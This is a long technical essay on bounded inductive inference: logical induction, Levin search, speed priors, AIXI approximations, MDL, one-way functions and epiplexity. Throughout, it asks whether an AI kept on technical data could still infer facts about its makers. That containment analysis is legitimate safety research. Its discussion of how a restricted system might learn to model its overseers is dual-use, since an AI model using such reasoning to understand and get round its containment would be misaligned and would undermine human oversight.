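
A reasoner with limited computing power can use logical induction to learn to guess the results of calculations it could never finish, as long as they follow a pattern it can recognise with little computation. It might therefore form sound expectations about evolved creatures without simulating any. But we can't use the theory to predict whether that would take a week or longer than the age of the universe.

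### Hypotheses that bid for control

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't make decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues deal with decisions directly. Their agent faces an endless series of choices and considers a class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts the reward for taking it. They call this predicted reward the hypothesis's promise.

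"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" counts an agent as rational if it meets two conditions. First, the agent's estimates of its rewards must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average over the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit. Suppose such an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. If it can't predict the digits, it learns to take the payment when it is above 0.5 and the digit when the payment is below 0.5.

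Such an agent can run as an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of wealth. A small allowance lets every hypothesis eventually bid again. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, though under mild conditions it can't run in the same amount.

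"Eventually" can be a very long time. In the sample schedule that Oesterheld and colleagues give, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. At that rate, the thousandth hypothesis would need a number of rounds more than 400,000 digits long to collect 1 point, the most that any choice can pay. It could grow rich sooner by winning an early auction at a low price, and a more generous schedule would shorten the wait but cause more overestimation early on. But the theorems cover only the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell a reasoner how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer for any given problem. Bounded optimality defines the best program for one machine and one set of tasks, but offers no general way to find it. The theory from Oesterheld and colleagues includes an algorithm, but allows the agent to behave foolishly for any finite period.

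### A learner smaller than its world

Unlike AIXI, a real agent has limited memory as well as limited time. The big world hypothesis holds that the world is always bigger than the learner, so the learner should keep adjusting a rough picture of it instead of settling on a final one. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by putting the agent inside its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells with simple local rules that can carry out any computation. The agent is a finite patch of the grid. Enlarging the patch gives the agent more memory, but the rest of the grid is always larger.

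Lewandowski and colleagues then propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

The measure is the complexity of what the agent will see and do over some period, minus the complexity of the same behaviour when the program gets the agent's past as an input. It is large when the agent's behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. The researchers prove that if an agent pursuing a practical approximation of this goal ever stops learning, it does worse than it could. In their experiments, linear networks sustained the measure and improved with size, while ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed.

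The theorem is less general than the hypothesis because it assumes a goal that rewards continued learning. A system whose only task is to solve physics exercises might eventually gain nothing from more learning. People can still be small enough to learn about in a big world. The 7.5 megabytes at the low end of Yudkowsky's range for a brain would take up a tiny part of a large modern network. A learner with limited memory has to choose what to keep, and whether that includes anything about people depends on how much it helps with the learner's task.

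### Distance from the ideal

Researchers disagree about whether to judge a bounded reasoner by how close it comes to the ideal. Genewein and colleagues do so in effect when they put AIXI at the end of a scale of machine intelligence. Garrabrant and colleagues support a similar view for a practical reason. They argue that engineers will find it easier to build reliable systems if they can relate their shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well in principle. They point out that Solomonoff's basic method of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in machine learning. Speed priors and AIXI-tl, which modify the ideal so that a computer can run it, belong to the same tradition.

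Russell and Subramanian suspect that a design which would reach the right answer given enough time is a poor starting point in the search for the best program on a real machine, but they admit they haven't proved this. Another reason for doubt comes from Good, who used "dynamic probabilities" to mean estimates that change as a reasoner thinks. These can't obey the ordinary laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation the reasoner hasn't done yet. Some of Simon's followers go further and reject optimisation altogether as a description of good thinking.

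The pump example suggests that the sceptics are right, at least about average distance. The computer starts out lacking about 10 bits of information about the fault. Checking the ten most probable hypotheses supplies 0.11 bits on average, and checking the ten dangerous ones supplies 0.06. Checking the probable hypotheses leaves the computer's beliefs closer to those of an exact Bayesian, but it earns 50 points less. The same applies to knowledge of people. A system could match the ideal inducer closely on a library of physics and learn nothing about the people who wrote it, if information about them accounted for very little of the log loss. Another system could be far from the ideal on almost every subject but understand people well because its training rewarded that.

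## Computable versions of the ideal

No program can calculate Solomonoff's mixture, so a computable version has to ignore slow programs, leave out most hypotheses, or use one good hypothesis instead of averaging over all of them.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as proving a theorem, where checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one. If either of two programs might solve such a problem and nobody knows which is faster, running both at half speed takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide by Hutter, uses this example to introduce Levin search, which runs all possible programs at once. Infinitely many programs cannot share the time equally, so a program of ℓ bits gets a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of it.

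*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes how a single processor can run Levin search in rounds. In a round with a budget of t steps, the processor runs every program of up to log₂ t bits, gives each program of length ℓ bits t × 2^(−ℓ) steps, and checks any answer the program outputs. If no answer is right, it doubles t and starts again. With a budget of 1,024 steps, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one.

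If some program of ℓ bits can find and check an answer in T steps, Levin search needs roughly 2^ℓ × T steps. The factor 2^ℓ is the same for small and large instances of a problem, so computer scientists call the search optimal up to a constant. The table shows how large the constant gets when the best program takes 1,000 steps and the computer does 10^18 steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers.

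| Length of the best program | Steps for Levin search | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^9 | a nanosecond |
| 60 bits | 10^21 | 19 minutes |
| 100 bits | 10^33 | 40 million years |
| 300 bits | 2 × 10^93 | 6 × 10^67 years |

A hundred bits is about twelve characters of text. Levin search is also slow if every program that solves a problem is slow, as most researchers expect for inverting one-way functions.

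Induction is also a search of this kind, because a computer can run a short, fast program and check whether it reproduces the data. But for a 7.5-megabyte description of a brain, the low end of Yudkowsky's range, the factor 2^ℓ has about 18 million digits. A search that found the description in small pieces, testing each against the data, could avoid most of this computation, but Levin's theorem doesn't guarantee that such pieces exist.

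Levin also turned the search into a measure of difficulty, Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min [ ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) ]

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to produce x, and the minimum is over all programs that produce x. Doubling the running time increases the sum by as much as adding one bit to the program. The sum is about 110 for both a 100-bit program that takes a thousand steps and a 90-bit program that takes a million.

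Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constants have to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests to Levin that they have a general method of guessing with quite small constants. Each bit that a programming language wastes doubles the search time, so the method would need a language that wasted almost none. Levin calls this only a feeling. It fairly challenges the assumption that universal search must be hopeless, but mathematicians start from centuries of earlier work, so the part of a new proof they have to guess may be short.

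The multiplicative constant can be reduced to five. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a method that searches for proofs that two programs compute the same thing and that one of them runs within a stated time. It spends most of its time on the fastest program found so far. The method takes at most five times as long as the best program with a provable time limit, plus the time needed to calculate that limit and a fixed delay. The delay grows as 2 to the power of the proof's length, so a proof of 1,000 bits could require more than 10^300 steps. Hutter warns that the standard notation for constants does not distinguish 1 from 10^42. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* points to a more practical use of Levin's idea, in searches of limited spaces where the slowdown is small.

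### Speed priors

Schmidhuber applied the same time-sharing to prediction in 2002. His speed prior gives little probability to data that no program can compute quickly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed it together with a variant of their own:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)) / t(p, x)

This is Solomonoff's sum with each program's weight divided by its running time. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's version differs only in its numerator, 2^(−2ℓ(p)), which penalises program length twice as heavily.

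The penalty reduces accuracy only slightly when the pattern is quick to compute. By the same reasoning as for dominance, the variant's total surprise at a sequence that program p prints is at most ℓ(p) + log₂ t bits. Suppose p is 1,000 bits long and takes n² steps to print n bits. Printing a million bits takes 10^12 steps, and log₂ 10^12 is about 40, so the limit on surprise is about 1,040 bits instead of Solomonoff's 1,000. This limit grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence.

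Filan and colleagues also cover environments that involve chance. They assume that a program can estimate the environment's probabilities in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. The variant's extra mistakes over n predictions then grow no faster than √(n log n), so the average per prediction shrinks to zero. They could not prove this for Schmidhuber's version, which is faster to compute.

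| | Schmidhuber's speed prior | The variant |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-time patterns it provably learns | those without chance | those with or without chance |
| Time to compute, worst case | exponential | doubly exponential |
| Time to compute on a polynomial-time sequence | polynomial | exponential |

These running times are upper limits. Exponential time means roughly 2^n steps for n bits, which is about a million for 20 bits. Doubly exponential time means roughly 2^(2^n) steps, which for 20 bits is a number with more than 300,000 digits.

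No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time on every sequence. The proof is Putnam's diagonal argument with a time limit. If a fast algorithm could compute either prior, another fast program could use it to build a sequence that the prior always predicted wrongly, but both priors provably make few mistakes on sequences built by fast programs. A polynomial-time predictor therefore cannot learn every polynomial-time pattern. In 1989 Vladimir Vovk avoided this problem by fixing a time limit in advance. His predictor is fast and learns every sufficiently simple pattern within the limit, but it may fail on patterns that take slightly longer to compute.

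### Whether slow hypotheses are less likely

Ignoring slow programs makes sense when computing time is limited. A speed prior also assigns lower probability to the hypotheses those programs represent.

The speed prior's penalty for long computations may be small for hypotheses about people. A program that simulates a universe for 10^120 steps loses only about 400 bits, whereas describing a brain takes megabytes. An inducer with a speed prior could still give such a universe nearly the weight that Solomonoff's does. Computing the hypothesis's predictions would be difficult, however, because it would require running the 10^120 steps.

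Quantum physics is a harder case. Its basic equations are short, but describing a general state of n two-state particles takes 2^n numbers, so 300 particles need about 2 × 10^90. Physicists believe that ordinary computers have no general shortcut. If a simulation takes 2^n steps, a speed prior penalizes it by n bits, or one for each particle. An apple contains about 10^25 atoms, so an exact quantum account of it would start at least 10^25 bits behind a fast approximation, which is more than any realistic data set could make up.

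Physicists accept quantum mechanics because it predicts experimental results, and they don't consider it less likely for being slow to simulate. Large quantum computers offer a practical test of whether slow computation should count against a theory. If ordinary computers can't simulate these machines quickly, a speed prior favours theories in which the machines stop working as they get larger. Someone who adopted the prior only to save computing time would have no reason to expect that failure.

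A hypothesis's running time also depends on the computer. Changing the programming language alters program lengths by a limited amount, and Filan and colleagues assume that changing the machine alters running times by a polynomial at most. Quantum computers probably violate that assumption, because they can simulate quantum physics quickly. A speed penalty is therefore a poor guide to what the world is like, though it is a sensible way to allocate computing time. In practice the penalty often does little harm to predictions, because fast approximations predict most everyday data well.

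### AIXI-tl

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, reports that a time-limited mixture is suitable for prediction but does not work as a replacement for the mixture in AIXI, which also has to plan. The alternative, AIXI-tl, chooses each action by a vote among all programs of up to l bits that take up to t steps per action.

Before it starts, AIXI-tl goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs that it can prove never overstate the reward they expect to earn under AIXI's mixture. At each step it runs all of these programs, and each one proposes an action with a rating, which is the reward it claims to expect. AIXI-tl takes the action with the highest rating. Without the proofs, a program that always printed an enormous rating would win every vote. (The auction from Oesterheld and colleagues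 deals with the same problem by making programs pay for their promises.)

AIXI-tl rates at least as high as any program within its limits that has a short enough proof, and its behaviour approaches AIXI's as the limits grow. But each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, where t is the time limit and l is the maximum program length in bits. A 300-bit program is shorter than 38 characters of text, yet there are about 2 × 10^90 such programs, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The initial search for proofs also takes exponential time.

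Requiring a proof also excludes agents that may be very good. A trained network might choose excellent actions, but nobody knows how to prove that it never overestimates its reward.

Hutter considered AIXI-tl only a first step and suggested that advanced theorem provers might replace its blind search. Automated mathematics has since improved greatly. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many with proofs formalised in the proof checker Lean. A good prover could pick out promising programs, but AIXI-tl would no longer be guaranteed to do at least as well as all the others unless the prover could also rule them out.

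### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) restricts the set of hypotheses so that a computer can average over all of them. Its agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, was the first practical approximation to AIXI.

Context tree weighting uses context trees as its hypotheses, which predict the next bit from the last few. One tree might use one probability after a 1, a second after 10 and a third after 00. Trees with more branches start with less weight. If a context has been followed by *a* zeros and *b* ones so far, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so three zeros and a single one give 0.3.

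The number of trees that look back up to 96 bits has more than 10^28 digits, but different trees share branches, so the agent can average over all of them exactly with about 96 updates per bit. At each branching point, it averages two numbers. One is the probability that the counts there give to the data so far. The other is the product of the corresponding numbers from the two branches below.

The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search. It draws random futures from its model, tries the more promising actions more often, and picks the action with the highest average reward.

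The agent learned to play eight small games almost perfectly without knowing the rules. Noughts and crosses against a random opponent took 500,000 steps of experience and about four seconds of planning per move. Poker with a three-card deck took five million steps. The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings and anything in its line of sight. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

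The agent was limited mainly by the hypotheses it could represent, though Veness and colleagues hoped that more computing power would improve its performance. Each step of Pac-Man took 26 bits, so a tree that looked back 96 bits covered less than four steps. By comparison, a single frame from the webcam in Yudkowsky's dialogue has 66 million bits. The agent also had to collect separate counts for each context, and could not apply what it had learned in one situation to a similar one.

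If MC-AIXI-CTW were given the physics exercises, it might learn which digits tend to follow which, and perhaps that round numbers are common. It would never infer an author, even with a longer file or a faster computer, because no context tree describes one.

Later researchers have mostly replaced explicit mixtures with trained networks, including networks trained on the output of random programs. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) also lists newer agent designs. In 2016 Jan Leike and colleagues analysed one that explores by acting on a single randomly chosen hypothesis at a time. Golden Handcuffs, which Ebtekar and Cohen proposed in 2026, is a pessimistic agent that sometimes hands control to a mentor, depending on how much reward it expects. Computable versions of Golden Handcuffs are still future work.

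### How close is close enough

A system can be close to the ideal on average and still be badly wrong about one environment. Suwandi considers a predictor whose probabilities differ from those of a mixture like Solomonoff's by a weighted average of η bits across all environments. An environment with K = 30 has a weight of about one in a billion, so errors there hardly affect the average. If η is 0.001, the total squared error in that environment could be around a million if it runs long enough. Suwandi proves that errors of this order are possible in infinitely many environments.

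Planning can make the errors worse, because the agent may prefer actions whose results its model overestimates, including actions that were rare in its training data. Describing our world probably takes far more than 30 bits, so a small average error guarantees almost nothing about how well a system predicts people.

Another way to approximate the ideal is to use only the best hypothesis. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, picks the hypothesis with the lowest total of

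λ × L(model) + L(data | model)

Here L(model) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, L(data | model) is its log loss on the data, and λ is the weight on length, with λ = 1 as the standard choice. Finding the exact minimum is usually infeasible, so *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a search finds only an approximate minimum.

If the chosen hypothesis is always within a fixed C bits of the minimum, λ is at least 1 and the true environment is among the hypotheses, the total expected squared error over all time is finite. At λ = 1, it is at most

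336 × 2^C × 2^K

With K = 10, this bound is about 344,000 for a perfect search and 352 million for a search that may miss by 10 bits. The bound for Solomonoff's mixture in the same environment is about 7. These are worst cases, but Li and colleagues prove that no bound of this kind can be much better.

When λ is below 1, a hypothesis that memorises the data can score better than one that learns how the data are generated. Suppose the data are fair coin tosses and λ is 0.5. Explaining a toss as chance takes one bit, while storing its result in the hypothesis counts as only half a bit. A hypothesis that stores every toss so far can therefore get the best score, then predict the next toss with complete confidence and be wrong half the time.

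The guarantee also fails, whatever the value of λ, if the permitted error is a percentage of the minimum. Suppose a search may return any hypothesis within 1% of the best score, and the data are again fair coin tosses. A hypothesis that the coin lands heads 55% of the time needs an average of 1.00725 bits per toss, while the true hypothesis needs 1. After a million tosses, the false hypothesis is about 7,250 bits worse, but the 1% allowance has grown to 10,000 bits, so the search may keep choosing it forever. A fixed allowance of 100 bits would typically exclude it after about 14,000 tosses. The theorem shows only that staying within 1% does not prevent a bad choice, not that every such search will make one.

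A model within the same 1% of the best possible compression could still miss everything that a technical library reveals about its authors. If the library compresses to ten billion bits at best, and knowing about the authors saves 10,000 bits, the 1% allowance is 100 million bits, far more than that saving. Developers usually report a model's log loss as an average per word or word fragment, and even a tiny gap per word adds up to many bits over a whole library.

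## Information that is in the data but cannot be extracted

A model can miss a pattern because the pattern saves too few bits to matter. It can also miss one that would save almost every bit if finding it takes too much computation, and cryptographers create patterns of this second kind on purpose.

### A short seed and a long string

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that turns a short random string, its seed, into a much longer string that looks random. One method is to encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key, and join the results. The numerical library JAX produces random numbers this way, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026).

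Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a billion. An ideal inducer that already knows the generator starts with 2^256 equally likely seeds, and each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 276 bits, the chance that any wrong seed survives is about one in a million, and the inducer can predict the rest of the string almost without error. One that didn't know the generator would need perhaps a few thousand more bits to identify its program, and would then predict just as well.

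A computer could also try the seeds one by one, but at 10^18 seeds a second, this would take about 4 × 10^51 years. If the generator is secure, no feasible method predicts the next bit noticeably better than tossing a coin.

| | Ideal inducer that knows the generator | Feasible program that knows the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss on a billion bits | about 256 bits | about a billion bits |
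| Wrong predictions | about 128 | about 500 million |

A longer string doesn't help the feasible program. The first 276 bits already determine the seed, and the program's only problem is finding it.

Putnam's diagonal argument also produces a sequence that defeats a given predictor, but the program that writes the sequence has to run the predictor, so it is slower than the predictor. A pseudorandom generator can be much faster than the predictors it defeats, and a single generator defeats all of them.

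Formally, a generator with a k-bit seed is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time test accepts its output and real coin tosses with almost the same probability, meaning that the difference shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in k. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when no polynomial-time program can guess the next bit of its output with a probability noticeably above one half.

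Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. The theorem does not prove that any particular generator is secure with a 256-bit seed. Confidence in a particular cipher comes mostly from years of failed attempts to break it.

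### Induction or cryptography

Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, connected one-way functions with Solomonoff's theory. They put a time limit on Solomonoff's prior M, so that M_T(x) counts only what the universal machine prints in its first T steps. (A speed prior penalises slow programs gradually, whereas M_T cuts them all off at the same point.)

One-way functions do not exist if and only if some efficient algorithm can estimate M_T. The algorithm receives x, T and a margin ε, and runs in time polynomial in T, 1/ε and the length of x. When x comes from any unknown source that runs within T steps, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of M_T(x), except with a probability of order ε.

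A one-way function makes it possible to build a pseudorandom function, a keyed rule whose answers look random to anyone without the key. An observer could ask for as many answers as it had time for and still be unable to predict the next one.

Conversely, suppose that every function that is fast to compute is also easy to invert on typical inputs. Running the universal machine for T steps is such a function, from its input tape to its output. Inverting it on the data so far gives a tape that could have produced them, and running the machine further on that tape gives a prediction. If the inverter samples almost uniformly from all such tapes, the predictions have almost the probabilities that M_T assigns, so the procedure approximates Solomonoff induction with a time limit.

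Impagliazzo and Levin omitted their proofs. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) gives the first written proof and describes a related theorem that Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020. Their theorem concerns K^t(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. Liu and Pass showed that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is hard to compute on average over uniformly random strings. A fast program that reliably computed K^t for typical strings would therefore break every cipher that depends on a one-way function.

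Hirahara and Nanashima extended the equivalence to several learning tasks. They showed that each task is feasible on average if and only if there are no infinitely-often one-way functions, which are functions that are hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths, though perhaps not at every length. In one task, the learner has to imitate the next observation from a source with a hidden state of s bits, which can change as the source produces observations. The learner needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) observations, where ε is the permitted error in its probabilities and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a 256-bit state, with ε and δ both at 0.1, that is 256,000 observations, apart from a constant factor.

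"On average" means that the learner is fast for typical hidden states. For the others, its running time grows exponentially with a quantity called computational depth:

depth of x = −log₂ (chance that a random program prints x within t steps) − K(x)

A deep string has a short description that takes a very long time to unpack. A fast source rarely produces one, since the chance that its output has more than k bits of depth is at most about t × 2^(−k), but a slow source may do so more easily.

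*Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) removes the restriction to typical cases under a stronger assumption, that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can estimate compressibility for every string x and every time limit t. With high probability, its estimate must be at least K(x) and at most K^t(x) plus a term of order log n, where n is the length of x. Such an algorithm would exist if every problem in NP (the problems whose solutions are easy to check) were easy on average for algorithms that never give a wrong answer. Nobody knows whether the absence of one-way functions alone would be enough.

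Under this assumption, one algorithm can predict the output of every program of s bits that runs within t steps. Its predicted probabilities are within ε of the true ones at a fraction 1 − δ of the positions, and its running time is polynomial in t. With s = 1,000 and ε and δ at 0.1, the guarantee requires at least 10^14 symbols, ignoring constant factors and a factor that depends on symbol size. A second version needs only about a million symbols, about as many as Solomonoff's ideal predictor by the same rough count. But the second version must be given the sequence length in advance, and its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ.

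One of the 2025 results, by Hirahara and Nanashima, needs no unproven assumption. It describes a family of polynomial-time algorithms for predicting the next bit. If any polynomial-time algorithm can predict a source to every fixed level of accuracy, then for each level some member of the family can too. A bounded inducer could therefore be universal in a limited sense, when compared with other efficient predictors rather than with Solomonoff's. But the theorem doesn't identify in advance which member will work, and the algorithms may be too slow to use.

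### Where the assumptions stand

Nobody has proved or disproved that one-way functions exist. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, was still open in early December 2026. If P equals NP, there are no one-way functions, because a proposed input can be checked by computing the function. If P does not equal NP, one-way functions may still not exist, since NP problems could be hard only on rare inputs, or hard on typical inputs in a way that cryptographers can't use.

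Russell Impagliazzo named the possibilities in 1995. In Heuristica, NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In Pessiland, they are hard on average, but one-way functions don't exist. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica" because many kinds of learning would be feasible there. In their mid-October survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) state that we still don't know which of these worlds we live in.

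Most researchers expect one-way functions to exist, but AI systems overturned several widely held beliefs in complexity theory in 2026, so expert consensus is weaker evidence than it used to be. It would be unwise to rely on an argument about superintelligence that treats the existence of one-way functions as proven.

Goldberg and colleagues compare five learning tasks. The hardest is to predict any sequence that a fast program generates, and the easiest is to do slightly better than chance on typical functions from a source that the learner may know in advance. Secure cryptography rules out an efficient general method for any of them. These results concern learners that must work for every small circuit, including those that compute ciphers, so they don't conflict with the success of trained networks. Physics exercises and English text may be much easier to learn.

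Even a proof that one-way functions don't exist might change little in practice. An algorithm that takes n^20 steps is efficient by the formal definition, but needs 10^60 steps for a thousand-bit input. The learner's running time also depends on how long the source runs, which matters a lot when the source is the history of a planet.

### Structure and noise for a limited observer

A billion pseudorandom bits contain only 256 bits of information by the usual measure, yet to a feasible observer they look like a billion bits of noise. Finzi and colleagues define two quantities that reflect the observer's limits. They start from the two-part code behind the minimum description length principle and allow only programs that run within a time limit T. For random data X, let P* be the program that minimises

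|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its average log loss on the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, S_T, and its log loss is the time-bounded entropy, H_T. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer with that time limit would use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

Suppose a file has a million bits. A 100-bit program that treats them as coin tosses has a log loss of 1,000,000 bits, for a total of 1,000,100. A 20,000-bit program captures some regularities and reduces the log loss to 900,000, for a total of 920,000. If no program within the time limit has a lower total, the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 900,000. A 3,000-bit program might reduce the log loss to 500,000, but it doesn't count if it exceeds the time limit.

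For the output of a pseudorandom generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that

n − 2 − nε(k) < H_T ≤ n + c and S_T ≤ c + nε(k)

when T allows any polynomial running time. Here n is the length of the output, k is the length of the seed, c is a constant, and ε(k) is the tiny advantage that an efficient test may have over guessing. If nε(k) is negligible, a million-bit output has about a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Its ordinary entropy is just k bits, because the seed determines everything.

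The definition averages over seeds. Each individual output has a short, fast program that prints it, namely the generator with the right seed built in, but that program is hard to find. Epiplexity limits a program's running time but not the time needed to find it, so in theory it can count structure that no feasible search would discover. The practical estimates partly avoid this problem by including the computation used for training.

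### Reading structure from a training curve

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information each network absorbs from its training data. Their simpler method takes the network's log loss when it first processes each training item, subtracts the finished network's log loss on the same item, and adds up the differences. The total is roughly the area between the training loss curve and its final level.

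For example, suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits to 3 bits per token over the first million tokens and then stays level. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) The area is ½ × 5 × 1,000,000, or 2.5 million bits. The area is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

This method is a heuristic with no guaranteed bound. A more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on data that the first generates, and adds up the KL divergences between the two networks' predictions. This gives an explicit code for the student but takes two to ten times as long. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, although the two methods rank data sets similarly. Both measure what a particular kind of network learned, and a better program might find structure that the networks missed.

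The first experiments used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change together in steps. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. The networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

| Rule | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
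|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | falls quickly, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | makes no progress | high | low |
| 54 | keeps falling slowly | medium | high |

Cellular automaton rules 15, 30 and 54 are equally short and take the same computation to run. An ideal inducer would soon identify any of them and then predict every row perfectly. For the networks, rule 15 was easy, rule 30 produced noise, and rule 54 produced a mixture of noise and learnable structure.

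In another experiment, which resembles the search for a seed, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells, hid h cells of the starting row, and trained networks to predict the result. The average loss settled at h bits, the lowest value possible. But the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2^h ways to fill in the hidden cells and discarded those that the output contradicted. Ten hidden cells would require 1,024 candidates, and 256 would require 2^256, as many as in the search that takes 4 × 10^51 years.

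Working backwards from a result often takes more skill than producing it. For example, a novelist can choose the murderer before writing the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from them. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games. Some networks saw the moves first and had to predict the final position, which requires only keeping track of the pieces. Others saw the final position first and had to predict the moves. The reversed order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. When tested later, networks trained on it did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

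Epiplexity also differed widely across natural data. With 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters, it was highest for web text, lower for chess, and lowest for small photographs. More than 99% of the information in the photographs was random to the networks, mostly in the exact pixel values. Structure was only a tiny fraction of the information in all three, so the size of a data set is a poor guide to how much a bounded inducer can learn from it.

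### Traces of people in technical data

A physics library contains unencrypted traces of people in its units, physical constants and round numbers. The designer of a restricted system therefore cannot rely on cryptographic hardness to prevent the system from drawing inferences from them.

The two-part code does suggest which inferences would be worth making. Describing a brain takes 60 million bits on the lowest estimate, so including that description would make the total code longer if it saved only the 10,000 bits of the earlier example. The best program would therefore leave out a full model of human motives and keep only facts about the authors that save more bits than they take to state, as a preference for round numbers easily does.

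An ideal inducer could avoid the 60 million bits by deriving people from the laws of physics and a record of chance events, but the computation required would be enormous. Molecular simulations typically advance about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds) at a time. With one operation per atom per step, simulating an apple of 10^25 atoms for one second would take 10^40 operations, or about 300 trillion years on a computer that performs 10^18 operations per second. Simulating evolution on Earth would take far more, since it lasted roughly four billion years and involved far more matter than an apple.

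Even if one-way functions did not exist, the theorems about feasible induction would not remove this obstacle, because they guarantee only a running time polynomial in that of the source. If the source is a step-by-step simulation of Earth's history, even a learner that took no longer than the source would never finish. A genome may also be a deep string, with a short description that takes billions of simulated years to expand, and the learners from 2023 are slow when the hidden information is deep.

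None of this proves that deriving human psychology from physics is infeasible. Cryptographers can prove that breaking some ciphers is at least as hard as a well-studied problem, but nobody has a similar proof for predicting what evolution produces. Rule 30, which researchers believe is one-way, suggests that a process's starting point can be hard to recover even if nobody designed the process as a cipher. But the networks still had plenty to learn from rule 54, which is just as simple. Evolution probably resembles rule 30 in some respects and rule 54 in others.

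A bounded inducer may not need to run the full simulation. In the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders travel across the grid and collide in predictable ways. An observer without the time to apply the rule to every cell can learn the common patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions, and use these to predict roughly what the grid will look like much later. The program for this is longer than the rule but needs much less computation.

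Finzi and colleagues found signs of such shortcuts with rule 54. They compared a network that had to predict a distant row directly with one that could write out the rows in between. With limited computation, the direct network predicted better, and its epiplexity rose with training, which they attribute to its learning more moving patterns and more kinds of collision. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, with much lower epiplexity, probably because it had found the simple rule. So the network with too little computation to simulate the process needed more concepts to predict the result.

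Biologists also reason about evolved creatures without tracking atoms. They can use natural selection and some simple mathematics to explain why animals compete for mates, care for relatives or deceive rivals. A capable restricted system might find the same explanations, which would give it useful expectations about its makers with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to simulate them.

The network that studied rule 54, however, learned from many examples of how the rows turned out, while a restricted system would have no examples of evolved creatures and would have to generate its own. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, shows that this can work. It received the rules and no human games, played against itself, and stored megabytes of strategy in its network. An observer with unlimited computation would learn nothing from those games that it could not derive from the rules,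 but a bounded observer would gain new knowledge from them. A restricted system that could run programs might similarly simulate small populations of competing agents and study how they behaved.

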